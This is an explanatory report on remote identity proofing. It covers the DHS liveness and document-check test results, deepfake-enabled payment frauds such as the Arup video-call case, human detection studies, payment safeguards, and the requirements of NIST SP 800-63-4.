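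Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive products met the threshold for accepting genuine users, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. Of the six active products, two met the threshold for accepting genuine users and three met the threshold for stopping attacks.

Three companies with good results have identified their products:

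| Product | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | About 18 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |

The times for active products cover the whole transaction with a real user, while the time for Paravision's covers only the software's analysis.

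Identy.io's product was the only one of the 18 to stop every attack, but it rejected more than the permitted 5% of genuine users. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's announcement of its result, reports that the product rejected 3.4% of genuine users on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones. A bank whose customers mostly use Android phones would therefore find it more acceptable than the overall rejection rate suggests.

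A product that scores zero may still accept some attacks. If the testers made 300 attempts against a product that wrongly accepts 1% of attacks, there would be about a 5% chance that every attempt failed. Attackers can also study a product for months and invent methods that the testers didn't try.

According to Mobile ID World, another company, Aware, announced that no Class A or B attack had succeeded against its active product. The announcement doesn't cover Class C, but if Identy.io's product was the only one with a perfect score, at least one Class C attack must have succeeded against Aware's.

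In the earlier demonstration, four of 21 products stopped every attack. The difference in results doesn't show that liveness detection has got worse, because the exercises tested different products and may have used attacks of different difficulty.

### Dim rooms and unsupervised selfies

The rally's volunteers took their pictures in a test facility, but a real applicant may be in a dark room with nobody to help. Researchers from the facility and DHS measured how much this matters in a separate study, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026). They tested nine commercial passive products on selfies of 634 volunteers, taken in September 2024 with the same three phone models. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users.

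| How the volunteers took the selfie | Products that rejected under 3% on every phone | Predicted rejection rate for a typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office lighting, with an automatic app and no help | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Very low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Some failure rates were much higher than the averages. One product rejected nobody under office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66% of the people photographed with the iPhone and only 4% of those photographed with the Samsung. A vendor that tested only in a bright office with a Samsung phone would have missed this problem.

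Howard and colleagues measured only how often the products rejected genuine people, so the study doesn't show whether low light also helps attackers. A bank that gets complaints from people in dark rooms could make the check less strict, but that would probably let more attacks through. It could instead ask people to turn on a light, at no cost to the bank.

### Three checks in a row

An applicant normally has to pass all three parts of a remote check, so the false rejections add up. If each part accepts 95% of genuine users, and failures on the three parts are independent, the whole check accepts about 86% of them (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

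SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that in the earlier demonstration, DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, face and liveness products, and the median combination accepted just 46% of genuine users. Three products that each accepted about 77% of genuine users would produce that result. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC runs the test laboratory and sells testing services, so it has a reason to stress the need for testing, but the figures come from a DHS study.

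SAIC also cites a study by the General Services Administration, which manages much of the US government's property and purchasing. The study tested five complete systems, and the median system accepted 85% of genuine users, with significant differences between demographic groups. The difference between 46% and 85% may be due to the choice of products. DHS tried thousands of combinations, including many that a sensible buyer would not choose, whereas the five systems were finished products.

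The rally's best results suggest that a careful buyer could do better than either. Microblink's document check accepted 96.85% of genuine cards, and Paravision's products wrongly rejected fewer than 0.1% of people at face matching and fewer than 0.5% at liveness detection. If the errors were independent, the three together would accept about 96% of genuine applicants, and the document check would cause nearly all of the refusals. The rally tested each part separately, so it did not measure the combined rate.

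The three parts don't combine in the same way against a fraudster, because he can choose an attack that avoids most of them. An OnlyFake customer who uses his own photo only has to beat the document check, and most document-check products in the rally missed the threshold. A thief with a genuine stolen card will usually pass the document check, but he has to defeat the face match or the liveness detection.

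### Anonymous volunteers

Companies applied to take part in the rally, so the products they entered may not have been typical of the market. A company with a weak product might have stayed away, although it had less reason to because DHS published the results under code numbers instead of names.

Anonymity may have persuaded more companies to enter, but it makes the results less useful to buyers. Four of the five companies that met all the face-matching goals have named themselves (Paravision, Aware, Incode and Shufti), and so have the two with the best document results. The company whose document checker rejected more than 97% of genuine cards has not, and banks may be using its product. A bank can ask its supplier whether it took part and under which number, then look up the full result. It should also ask whether the product has changed since the test, because the supplier may have fixed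 faults or introduced new ones.

The companies' announcements are partly accurate, but some of their claims make the results look better than they were. Incode's product, for example, met the goal for accepting genuine cards but let through nearly one forgery in seven. A buyer who read only about the goals it met would not have known about the forgeries.

### Injected video and AI-generated documents

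The liveness track tested presentation attacks, and the published results include no rate for injection attacks. In its announcement, Identy.io describes injection as a separate threat, and the one that is growing fast. The company argues that software that only examines a finished picture can't protect against injection, so the service has to control the capture. Identy.io has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a product that controls capture, but NIST has a similar view of liveness detection.

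In a post about its results in the document track, Incode lists resistance to injection attacks among the government goals it met. This conflicts with the other accounts of that track, which describe only genuine and forged documents and report error rates that don't measure resistance to injection. Incode may have been describing what its product can do, or the rally's general purpose. The claim doesn't help a buyer without a published rate for injection attacks.

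*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, which sets out methods of injection and a way for laboratories to evaluate defences against them. The specification complements the older international standard for presentation attacks. But in February 2026, Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* reported that standardised tests for injection were still maturing.

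In December 2024, before the rally began, DHS was looking for ways to prevent injected deepfakes in live video and warned that "few detectors are robust" across the various methods of making them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*.

The 2025 results don't show how well the products handle AI-generated media either. Some screens that testers held up to the cameras may have shown deepfakes, and some forged cards may have had AI-generated portraits, but the published results don't give separate error rates for these fakes. Microblink's 0.88% applies to the forgeries that DHS supplied. Its rate could be higher or lower for pictures like OnlyFake's, which show cards that never physically existed.

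In September 2026 DHS announced that it would expand the rally to explicitly cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). It opened applications in stages for document checking, face matching and attack detection, along with a programme for sharing deepfake data.

The new tests would be most useful if they tested each product on conventional and AI-generated forgeries at the same setting. If a product accepted 1% of the conventional forgeries and 10% of the AI-generated ones, that would be direct evidence that AI had made the fakes better. If it accepted 1% of each, the main danger from AI would be that more people could make forgeries, or make more of them. A single error rate for both kinds combined wouldn't show which was the case.

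## Arup: a payment approved on a faked video call

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to fraudsters. He thought the company's chief financial officer had ordered the payments in a video meeting, but everyone in the meeting except him was a deepfake. The DHS rally measured how well software compares faces, whereas the Arup employee relied only on his memory of what his colleagues looked like.

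### From a suspicious message to 15 transfers

In mid-January the employee received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for help with a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first. He then joined what the fraudsters called an encrypted meeting with four to six other people. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he recognised staff from the finance department at headquarters. Seeing them seems to have settled his doubts.

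The employee introduced himself briefly and had no chance to say anything else. The supposed chief financial officer gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, and the fraudsters sent more instructions by instant message. According to the South China Morning Post, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week.

The fraud was discovered about a week later, when he contacted headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). They publicised the case in February without naming the company, and Arup said in May that it was the victim.

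### How the fraudsters faked the meeting

*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, says police believe the fraudsters made the whole meeting in advance, using video clips and recordings of the chief financial officer's voice that were publicly available online. The employee had no chance to ask questions, which a recording could not have answered. A police inspector told The Standard that such fraudsters pose as busy superiors because subordinates are reluctant to interrupt them.

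The number of people in the meeting probably helped the fraud succeed too. Police told Harvey Kong, for *Everyone looked real*, that earlier victims in Hong Kong had seen one fake person at a time. At Arup, several familiar people seemed to be taking the transaction seriously, so each fake made the others more believable.

Police said in February that the fraudsters had also held one-to-one video calls with other Hong Kong staff. A recording is harder to use in a one-to-one call, so they may have swapped faces live, or they may have kept those calls just as one-sided. No new information about the attackers had come out by late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*. Investigators haven't said publicly what software the fraudsters used, so nobody outside the investigation can say how much skill or money the fake required.

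In May 2024 fraudsters used a similar method on a trading company in Hong Kong. An employee spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudsters played altered versions of public videos.

These were two of the three deepfake frauds that Hong Kong police recorded between January 2023 and May 2024. The legislator who prompted the government's reply had cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in one year. Later government figures show three cases for January to November 2024, which suggests that only one more was recorded after May. The official count does not support a tenfold rise, though the true number could be much higher because police can count only the frauds that victims report and recognise as deepfakes.

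### Why there was no identity check to defeat

"None of our systems were compromised," Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). The employee used his own access to make payments he believed were real. The fraudsters didn't log in as the chief financial officer, match his face to a document or get past liveness detection.

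He authenticated his colleagues informally, by recognising them, as people do all day. Recognising someone used to be good evidence of who they were, because few criminals could imitate several people at once, on video, to someone who knew them.

The Arup fraud is one of the better examples of AI making a forgery more convincing, and not only cheaper to make, because the message alone had made the employee suspicious and the meeting changed his mind. After the fraud, Greig used free software to make a live deepfake of himself. It took him about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result very convincing. But fraudsters who record a meeting in advance can make several versions and play only the best one.

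### Fake executives and human lawyers

Fraudsters have since combined cloned voices with live actors. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that federal prosecutors in New York had charged three men. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The men allegedly took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Police arrested them in Spain and Britain, and they have not stood trial.

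Prosecutors say the group emailed an employee in the name of the company's chief executive, then used AI to imitate his voice, and sometimes his face, on a call. The impersonator referred the employee to a supposed outside lawyer, who explained where to send the money. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that one defendant mostly played the lawyers himself, using a handwritten script. The group needed to clone the chief executive's voice because the employee might recognise it, but a human could play the lawyer because nobody at the company was likely to know how he sounded.

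In February 2026, someone defrauded Fideuram, a private bank owned by Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, by sending a WhatsApp message in the name of Intesa's chief executive and using AI to clone the voice of a well-known business lawyer. About €95 million left the bank for foreign accounts, and €36 million was still missing in September, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

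### A voice as a password

Some banks have let customers identify themselves on the phone by voice. Software compares the caller's voice with a recording made at enrolment. A good clone is designed to closely match the customer's voice, which she can't change after a criminal copies it.

In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), Joseph Cox, the reporter who later tested OnlyFake, describes getting past the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. He played generated recordings of his voice down the phone and gave his date of birth, after some earlier attempts had failed. Cox made the clone himself, so AI certainly defeated the check, but one success on his own account doesn't show how often thieves manage it. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference it terrified him that some institutions still accepted a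 voiceprint to move large sums.

### Resetting an account by phone

An attacker who rings a company's help desk often doesn't need a cloned voice. Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 break-in. According to Clorox's complaint, someone rang the help desk Cognizant ran, claimed to be an employee, and got the agent to reset the employee's password and second login factor without asking for proof of identity. Clorox put its losses at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk work.

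Clorox didn't allege any use of AI. An agent who takes calls from thousands of strangers doesn't know how most of them should sound, so an attacker needs only a confident voice. A cloned voice would help more at a small company, where the person answering knows the employee being impersonated. AI could still make such attacks more common at large companies if software can make the calls, because the attacker would no longer need a persuasive person for each one.

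### Job interviews with the wrong person

Employers who hire remotely may never meet the person they pay. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that teaches staff to spot fraud, revealed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer by mistake. The application included a stock photo altered with AI, and the engineer looked like the photo in four video interviews. He passed the background check because he used a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when his new work laptop started loading malicious software.

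The only proven use of AI there was a single picture, and a human did the rest. Other North Korean workers have relied on stolen identities and local helpers. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her house so the workers appeared to be logging in from the United States.

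Prosecutors have described a live face swap in a different kind of employment fraud. The US Department of Justice charged senior staff at a telecommunications company who had allegedly kept collecting an employee's salary after he left in 2020. When the human resources department asked for an exit interview in 2025, the staff allegedly found someone to impersonate him. The department then asked for a video call, and the impostor allegedly used an AI program to show the former employee's face. If the charges are true, the fraudsters had a way to fake a sensible check that would once have exposed the impostor.

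### How well people recognise fakes

Experiments suggest most people would have done no better than the employee at Arup. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked people to sort images of faces into real and generated. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, did the same with short speech recordings in English and Mandarin.

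| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, faces | 315 | 48% correct |
| Nightingale and Farid, faces, after training and with feedback | 219 | 59% correct |
| Mai and colleagues, speech | 529 | Spotted 73% of the fakes |

The World Economic Forum (2025) says people identify deepfakes with 55–60% accuracy, but doesn't name a study. Guessing would give 50%. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found a similar overall accuracy of about 56%.

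*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) addresses a question closer to the one at Arup. Listeners who heard a real voice and a clone of it took the two for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or generated, they recognised the clones as generated about 60% of the time.

Participants in these experiments knew that some of the material was fake and were looking for it, while an employee on a call is thinking about the transaction, so real victims should be worse at noticing fakes. However, the Arup employee had seen some of his colleagues before, whereas participants usually judge strangers. The speech in the 2023 study came from older software, so the 73% figure is probably too high for current clones.

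Even a modest ability to spot fakes would be hard to use. Suppose Anna works in a finance department and takes 1,000 genuine calls and one fake one in a year, and she judges 60% of each kind correctly. She would wrongly suspect 400 genuine calls and still have a 40% chance of missing the fake one, so she would soon learn to ignore her suspicions.

Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test them with questions. Either test would probably have exposed a recording, and would have been easy to try at Arup. But a scammer using live face-swapping software can turn their head and talk, and a well-prepared one may know the answers. Head turns will also distort the image less as the software improves.

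### Calling back on a known number

The employee could have ended the meeting and rung the chief financial officer on the number in the company's directory. The fraudsters didn't control that phone, so the quality of the deepfake wouldn't have mattered. The call would probably have worked, since he eventually discovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, about two weeks too late.

The number has to come from a source the caller can't influence. In the New York case, the fake chief executive told the employee which lawyer to call, so a call to confirm the deal would have reached another member of the group. According to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, which draws on the indictment, the lawyers' names generally belonged to real people at real firms. Looking up the name would have revealed nothing wrong, but calling the firm's switchboard would probably have reached the real lawyer,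 who knew nothing about the deal.

A call-back fails if the attacker has taken over the phone number or if nobody makes the call. Fraudsters work hard to prevent the call. The defendant's script included language meant to stop employees talking to colleagues, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026). Brinsa quotes a reply prepared for anyone who asked who else had signed a confidentiality agreement. It said that the boss had expected the question and the answer was "not yet". Requiring a call-back for every large payment makes it easier for an employee to check, because he then isn't accusing his boss of anything.

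### Asking a second person to approve

A second approver would have helped at Arup only if that person checked the request independently. According to the Hong Kong government's account, the employee authorised the transfers, but it doesn't mention whether anyone else had to agree. The fraudsters had contacted other staff in the same office, and The Standard reports that those staff were deceived too. If one of them had been the second approver, they might have approved the payments after hearing the same false story.

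After a deepfake deceives one employee, the outcome can still depend on what a second person does. According to Brinsa's account of the indictment, the New York group used a deepfake in October 2024 to trick an investment bank employee into authorising a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. Prosecutors don't explain why. The staff may have questioned the deal, or the payment may have broken a routine rule.

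Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the chairman of Fideuram himself believed the request and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers. So more than one person handled the payments, but the finance staff were following the chairman's order. If the second approver works for the first, the company needs a rule that lets a junior employee refuse an order, even from the chairman.

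### Holding the payment

A waiting period gives people time to notice a mistake, but a short one would have done little at Arup. The transfers took about a week and the employee contacted headquarters about a week after that, so the earliest payments were roughly two weeks old by then. A company that held all its payments that long would soon have trouble with its suppliers.

A one-day hold would have helped if somebody had used the day to check the payments. Arup had probably never paid those five accounts before. If its bank had held the first payment to each new account and notified the real chief financial officer, he could have stopped the fraud before any money left. The notice would have served as a call-back that didn't depend on the deceived employee.

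Reporting a fraud quickly also matters after the money has been sent. In a Singapore scam in March 2025, a victim paid money into a local account, and more than US$494,000 of it went on to accounts in Hong Kong. On 27 March, when the scammer asked for another $1.4 million, he realised he had been scammed and alerted his bank. The next day, Hong Kong's anti-fraud officers froze all the money that had reached those accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). With a week's start, fraudsters can move the money through other accounts or into cryptocurrency.

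### Approving with a key

A phishing-resistant key is a small device, or a phone, that signs a login only for the genuine website. If the site is a convincing copy, the key produces nothing an attacker can use. These keys are among the best protections against stolen passwords, but nobody stole a password at Arup, and the employee could have logged in with one and still sent the money.

A private key would have helped if Arup had paid large sums only after the executive who ordered them used his key to approve the amount and the recipient in the company's own payment system. The fraudsters could have copied the chief financial officer's face and voice from public videos, but not the private key on his device. The employee wouldn't have had to judge whether the meeting was real, because an instruction given on video would have had no effect without that approval.

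That protection works only if the company is equally strict about replacing keys. If the help desk will register a new key for anyone who calls and sounds like the chief financial officer, a fraudster can call the help desk instead of faking a video meeting. Staff could require the caller to use a spare key registered earlier, or to collect a new one in person from someone who checks their identity.

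## NIST SP 800-63-4: the US standard for identity assurance

An identity assurance standard sets out what a service must check before accepting that people are who they claim to be, and grades the result by how much confidence it deserves. It also sets how well individual products, like those tested in the DHS rally, must work, which checks a service must combine, and what the service must do for honest people who fail them.

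The US standard is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, or SP 800-63-4. Its volume on identity proofing, by Temoshok and colleagues, defines three assurance levels, which let organisations rely on each other's identity checks. If a company has checked Carla's identity at level 2, a benefits agency can accept the result without examining her licence again, because both know what level 2 involves.

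### How an agency picks a level

An agency starts by asking what would happen if the wrong person got in. GSA's *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2026) has federal agencies rate the possible harm as low, moderate or high in five categories: the agency's mission, trust and reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. The risk can differ within one website. For example, a visitor looking up national parks doesn't need to prove their identity, but someone retrieving tax records does.

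The agency must also consider how the checks themselves could cause harm, such as by collecting too much personal data or shutting out people who need the service. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025), a briefing on the new edition, treats this as a separate kind of risk that can change the final level. The agency then records its decision and reasons in an acceptance statement.

### What the three levels require

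The levels depend partly on the strength of the applicant's evidence, which NIST grades as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence, such as a phone or bank account, comes from an organisation that followed formal procedures to identify its customer. Strong evidence, such as a physical driving licence, also carries a photo or other biometric, and its issuer is subject to regular outside oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, adds the issuer's digital signature.

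| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece, fair or better | One superior piece, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Same as level 2 |
| Validation: is it genuine and accurate? | Inspect the evidence and compare the details with a reliable source | Same, but superior evidence needs a signature check | Same as level 2 |
| Verification: does it belong to the applicant? | For one piece, for instance with a code sent to a validated address | For every piece, if the applicant is remote | For the strongest piece, by comparing a face or other biometric |
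| Can it be remote? | Yes | Yes | No |

A passport counts as superior evidence only if the provider (the organisation that does the proofing) checks the signature on the chip. Otherwise it counts as strong evidence, and the applicant needs a second piece. ABN AMRO's app asked for a photographed passport and a selfie, which would therefore fall short of level 2.

Level 3 requires no more evidence than level 2, but the applicant has to appear before a trained agent, either in person or by video from a kiosk the provider controls, so an attacker can't inject a deepfake from his own laptop. The provider also keeps a biometric sample. If Carla has a level 3 account with the strongest kind of login and loses her key, she has to come in and match that sample, so a forger can't use an easier recovery process instead.

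GSA's summary of the levels says that level 3 requires multiple pieces of superior evidence, but the standard accepts one superior piece, or a strong piece with a fair one. An agency that followed the summary would turn away people who qualify under the standard.

### Carla applies at level 2

Suppose Carla applies from home for an online account with a benefits agency. She offers her driving licence, which is strong evidence, and her mobile phone account, which is fair evidence.

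1. The provider collects her name, date of birth, address and a government identifier, such as her licence number.
2. Its app photographs the licence live, looks for signs that a physical card is present, examines the security features and compares the barcode with the printed details.
3. The provider compares her details with a reliable source. NIST gives AAMVA's licence-checking service as an example.
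4. Carla takes a selfie. Software compares it with the portrait on the licence and checks that she is a live person.
5. The provider sends a code of at least six digits to her phone, and she has ten minutes to enter it.
6. The provider checks that official records don't list her as dead, and looks for signs of fraud in her internet connection.
7. It opens the account, helps her register a way to log in, and sends a notice to a validated postal address or phone number. The notice explains what to do if she never applied.

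Carla can also reach level 2 without having software compare her face. A trained agent can do this instead, or the provider can post a code to the address on her licence after confirming that address with an authoritative source. A code sent within most of the United States lasts 21 days. Better deepfakes don't help attackers intercept it. Temoshok and colleagues consider posted codes a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks because they slow attackers down, but warn that relatives or mail thieves can intercept them.

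The standard's third route uses digital evidence. Carla could log in to an existing account or present a signed credential from a wallet on her phone, as Europeans will be able to do with the EU's digital wallet.

### The numerical limits

The standard sets limits on how often the automated checks may be wrong. Most of them correspond to something that DHS has measured.

| Error | NIST's limit | What it allows | Government test results |
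|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 1 in 10,000 or better | One impostor in 10,000 matches another person's photo | Equals the rally's goal |
| False non-match | 1 in 100 or better | One genuine person in 100 fails to match their own photo | Equals the rally's goal |
| Impostor attack accepted | Below 0.07 | Just under 7 in 100 attacks with masks, photos or screens succeed | From 0% to 3.3% for three leading liveness products |
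| Forged document accepted | 0.1 or less | 10 in 100 forgeries pass | 0.88% for Microblink, 13.79% for Incode |
| Genuine document refused | 0.1 or less | 10 in 100 genuine documents fail | 3.15% for Microblink, 0.6% for Incode |

For face matching, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000, a rate the rally treated as a goal for mature products. The rally's threshold was one in 2,000, so a product could meet it and still have five times the false match rate NIST allows. Only five of the 16 products met all the rally's face-matching goals.

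The 0.07 figure applies to the whole system, so an attack counts as a success only if the fake passes the liveness check and matches the victim. The rally tested liveness detection separately. A complete system may do somewhat better than its liveness detector, because some fakes that pass the liveness check won't match the victim.

The standard also requires that results for any sex, age group or skin tone be at most 25% worse than for the whole population. If the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's rate may exceed 1 in 8,000. The difficulty of meeting this limit depends on how testers choose the impostors. Most products would probably fail if testers compared the members of each group only with one another. In the rally, the median product's false match rate rose elevenfold when DHS paired people of similar age, sex and race.

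Providers may also search a new applicant's face against everyone already enrolled, which might have exposed the man at ABN AMRO sooner. At most 1 search in 1,000 may wrongly flag someone, and a person must review each match before the provider refuses the applicant. With 100,000 honest applicants, that means a manageable 100 reviews at most.

The standard requires periodic independent testing of face matching and liveness detection, but only recommends it for document checking, which performed worst in the rally. A provider can therefore test its document checker on forgeries it chose itself, though it must publish the results and test in conditions like those of its real users. Testing in realistic conditions matters for liveness detection too, because Howard and colleagues found that performance declined markedly in low light.

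### Why allow one forged document in ten?

A false accept rate of 10% looks very lax compared with the limit for face matching. In the earlier example of 100,000 applications with 1,000 forgeries, a product that only just met both document limits would accept 100 forgeries and refuse 9,900 genuine cards. Microblink's product would accept about 9 forgeries and refuse about 3,119 genuine cards.

One likely reason is that the available products couldn't do much better. At least two of the seven products in the rally failed to meet even this limit for forgeries. A limit of 1% might have left agencies with a single supplier, or pushed suppliers to reject many more genuine documents.

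The document check is also only one of several checks. Comparing the details with a reliable source would catch an OnlyFake customer who invented a name and licence number, but not one who put his own photo beside Carla's real details. Suppose 1,000 thieves try the second method, each with a different victim. If 100 of the forged licences pass the document check, those thieves will also pass the records check and the face match, but each still needs a second piece of evidence. If one in 20 of them controls the victim's phone account, five succeed.

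That is a reasonable defence of the limit, but it depends on the second piece being hard to get. A thief might first open a phone account in the victim's name. NIST recommends checking how long an account has existed and whether its number has recently moved to another device, but doesn't require either check.

Repeated attempts are another weakness, so a provider near the limit needs to notice when the same person keeps coming back with different forgeries.

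The 10% limit applies only to software that examines pictures of documents. It doesn't apply to signature checks, where better forgeries don't help an attacker, or to human inspectors. The standard requires inspectors to have training, proper tools and a yearly assessment, but it sets no maximum error rate for them.

### Injection and forged media

This edition adds controls against injection attacks and deepfakes. They apply to all remote proofing that uses document images, biometric capture or video sessions, including calls with trained staff.

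| Providers must | Providers should |
|---|---|
| Look for evidence that a genuine sensor produced the images, for instance by detecting virtual cameras or modified phones | Authenticate the camera, or have the device prove that it is genuine (device attestation) |
| Analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery | Look for traces of known generative AI tools |
| Test automated detectors on forged and genuine media, and document what they miss | Have people review media to catch the detectors' mistakes |
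| Send data only over encrypted, authenticated connections | Use passive forgery detection wherever they capture images |
| In attended video, train staff to spot manipulation and make random requests for movement | |

In an attended session, for example, the agent might ask Carla to pass an object between her face and the camera. A recording like the one at Arup couldn't respond. Live face-swapping software might, although swapping a face is harder when an object passes in front of it.

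Device attestation usually means that hardware in the phone signs a statement about the phone and its software. It would make some injection attacks much harder, because an attacker's laptop couldn't easily produce a valid statement. But it could exclude people who have old phones or who apply through a browser on a library computer, which may be why NIST recommends it but doesn't require it.

Checking for traces of generative tools is a less durable defence. New image models leave different traces, which detectors may miss, just as morph detectors did poorly on pictures from unfamiliar programs. A provider that relied on a list of known tools would have to keep updating it as new ones appeared.

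Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that live document capture and liveness detection "are not sufficient to address all possible cases" of injection and forged media. The additional controls should help, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate for deepfakes or injected video. A provider could comply with a detector that misses half the fakes in its own tests if it documents the figure and gives it to relying parties that ask. It doesn't have to publish that figure, although it must publish its biometric results.

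A limit would mean little without an agreed way to measure performance. Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026) advertised a year-long post at NIST to improve the measurement of real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention. NIST was still working on these measurements nine months after the standard came out.

NIST names international standards for testing face matching and liveness detection, but no method for testing defences against injection attacks. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 gives laboratories such a method. iProov, which sells products in this market, calls it the benchmark and expects ISO 25456, now in development, to extend such tests internationally. An American agency could ask its supplier for a CEN/TS 18099 result even though the US standard doesn't require one.

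The nearest European equivalent for remote proofing is TS 119 461 from the standards body ETSI, which covers identity proofing for trust services such as companies that issue qualified signatures. The French and German cybersecurity agencies prefer reading a document's chip to judging a picture of the document. NIST also ranks signed evidence highest, but it lets Carla reach level 2 by photographing her licence, which has no chip.

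### Watching for fraud across many applications

The standard requires every provider to run a fraud programme, because a check on one application can't show that the same gang has sent 500 others. The programme must defend against automated attacks, look for suspicious internet connections, check death records and tell relying parties about suspected fraud. It must also guard against dishonest staff, who could approve a false applicant without any forgery.

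The standard recommends but does not require several checks that would help against repeated attempts, such as recognising a device that has applied before, spotting unusual bursts of applications and flagging risky postal addresses. These checks don't depend on whether a picture looks real, so they could still work even if AI forgeries became perfect. But they can also flag a family that shares one computer, or a shelter where many people use the same address.

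Providers must give victims a way to report impersonation. This and the notice sent after each successful application give Carla a chance to stop a fraud that every earlier check missed.

### People who can't pass the checks

A provider can meet NIST's limits and still refuse many genuine applicants. NIST allows a document checker to refuse up to 10% of genuine cards and a face matcher to refuse up to 1% of genuine users. If a provider's checks refuse that many, its liveness detector refuses another 5%, and the errors are independent, about 15 in every 100 genuine applicants fail (1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95). The total could be higher, because the standard sets no separate limit on how often liveness detection may refuse genuine users.

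Others can't start the process. Ruth is 82, has let her licence expire, and doesn't own a smartphone. A provider may accept an expired licence if its policy allows. Her daughter could help her photograph it, and the provider could post a code to Ruth's address. For the second piece of evidence, the provider could pay a few cents into her bank account and ask her for the exact amount. If the provider offers all these options, Ruth can reach level 2 without a selfie.

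Someone with no fixed address or bank account would need more help. Temoshok and colleagues describe two kinds:

- A trusted referee works for the provider, the relying party or a third party, and has training to judge unusual cases. The referee might accept a recent marriage certificate as the explanation for a changed surname.
- An applicant reference is someone who knows the applicant and can vouch for them, such as a social worker. The reference must first pass identity proofing at the same level or higher.

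The final standard recommends trusted referees, which an earlier draft had required, according to NIST. Providers must have a process for handling exceptions, but they can largely choose its form. They must accept applicant references for people under 18.

Offering more options costs money. Buttle (2024), commenting on the draft for the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, objected to requiring providers to offer several kinds of proofing. She argued that commercial companies might offer only one kind, and that an agency could ask for a package if it wanted more. The final text encourages providers to offer a choice but doesn't require it. This keeps small or specialised companies in the market, but an agency that buys only the cheapest automated service may leave Ruth with no way to prove her identity.

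Exceptions give attackers another way in. A fraudster who can't get past the software may try to win a referee's sympathy with a false story, or appear on the video call as a deepfake. Referees need training to recognise signs of manipulation and coercion. The agency can also restrict a new account until it has better evidence of the person's identity, for instance by letting them read general information but not change where a benefit is paid.

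When an honest applicant fails, the provider must offer an easy way to find and use a process for complaining and getting the problem fixed. But NIST advises against telling applicants exactly why they failed, because a thief who learned that a Social Security number was wrong could correct it and try again. Carla, whose record may contain a typing error, gets the same vague answer as the thief and may not know what to fix.

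Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* that identity services have to address security and fraud while remaining usable. Making a single automated check stricter usually improves security but makes the service harder to use. Offering a second route that uses different evidence can improve access without making forgery easier, but it adds cost.

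### What changed since 2017

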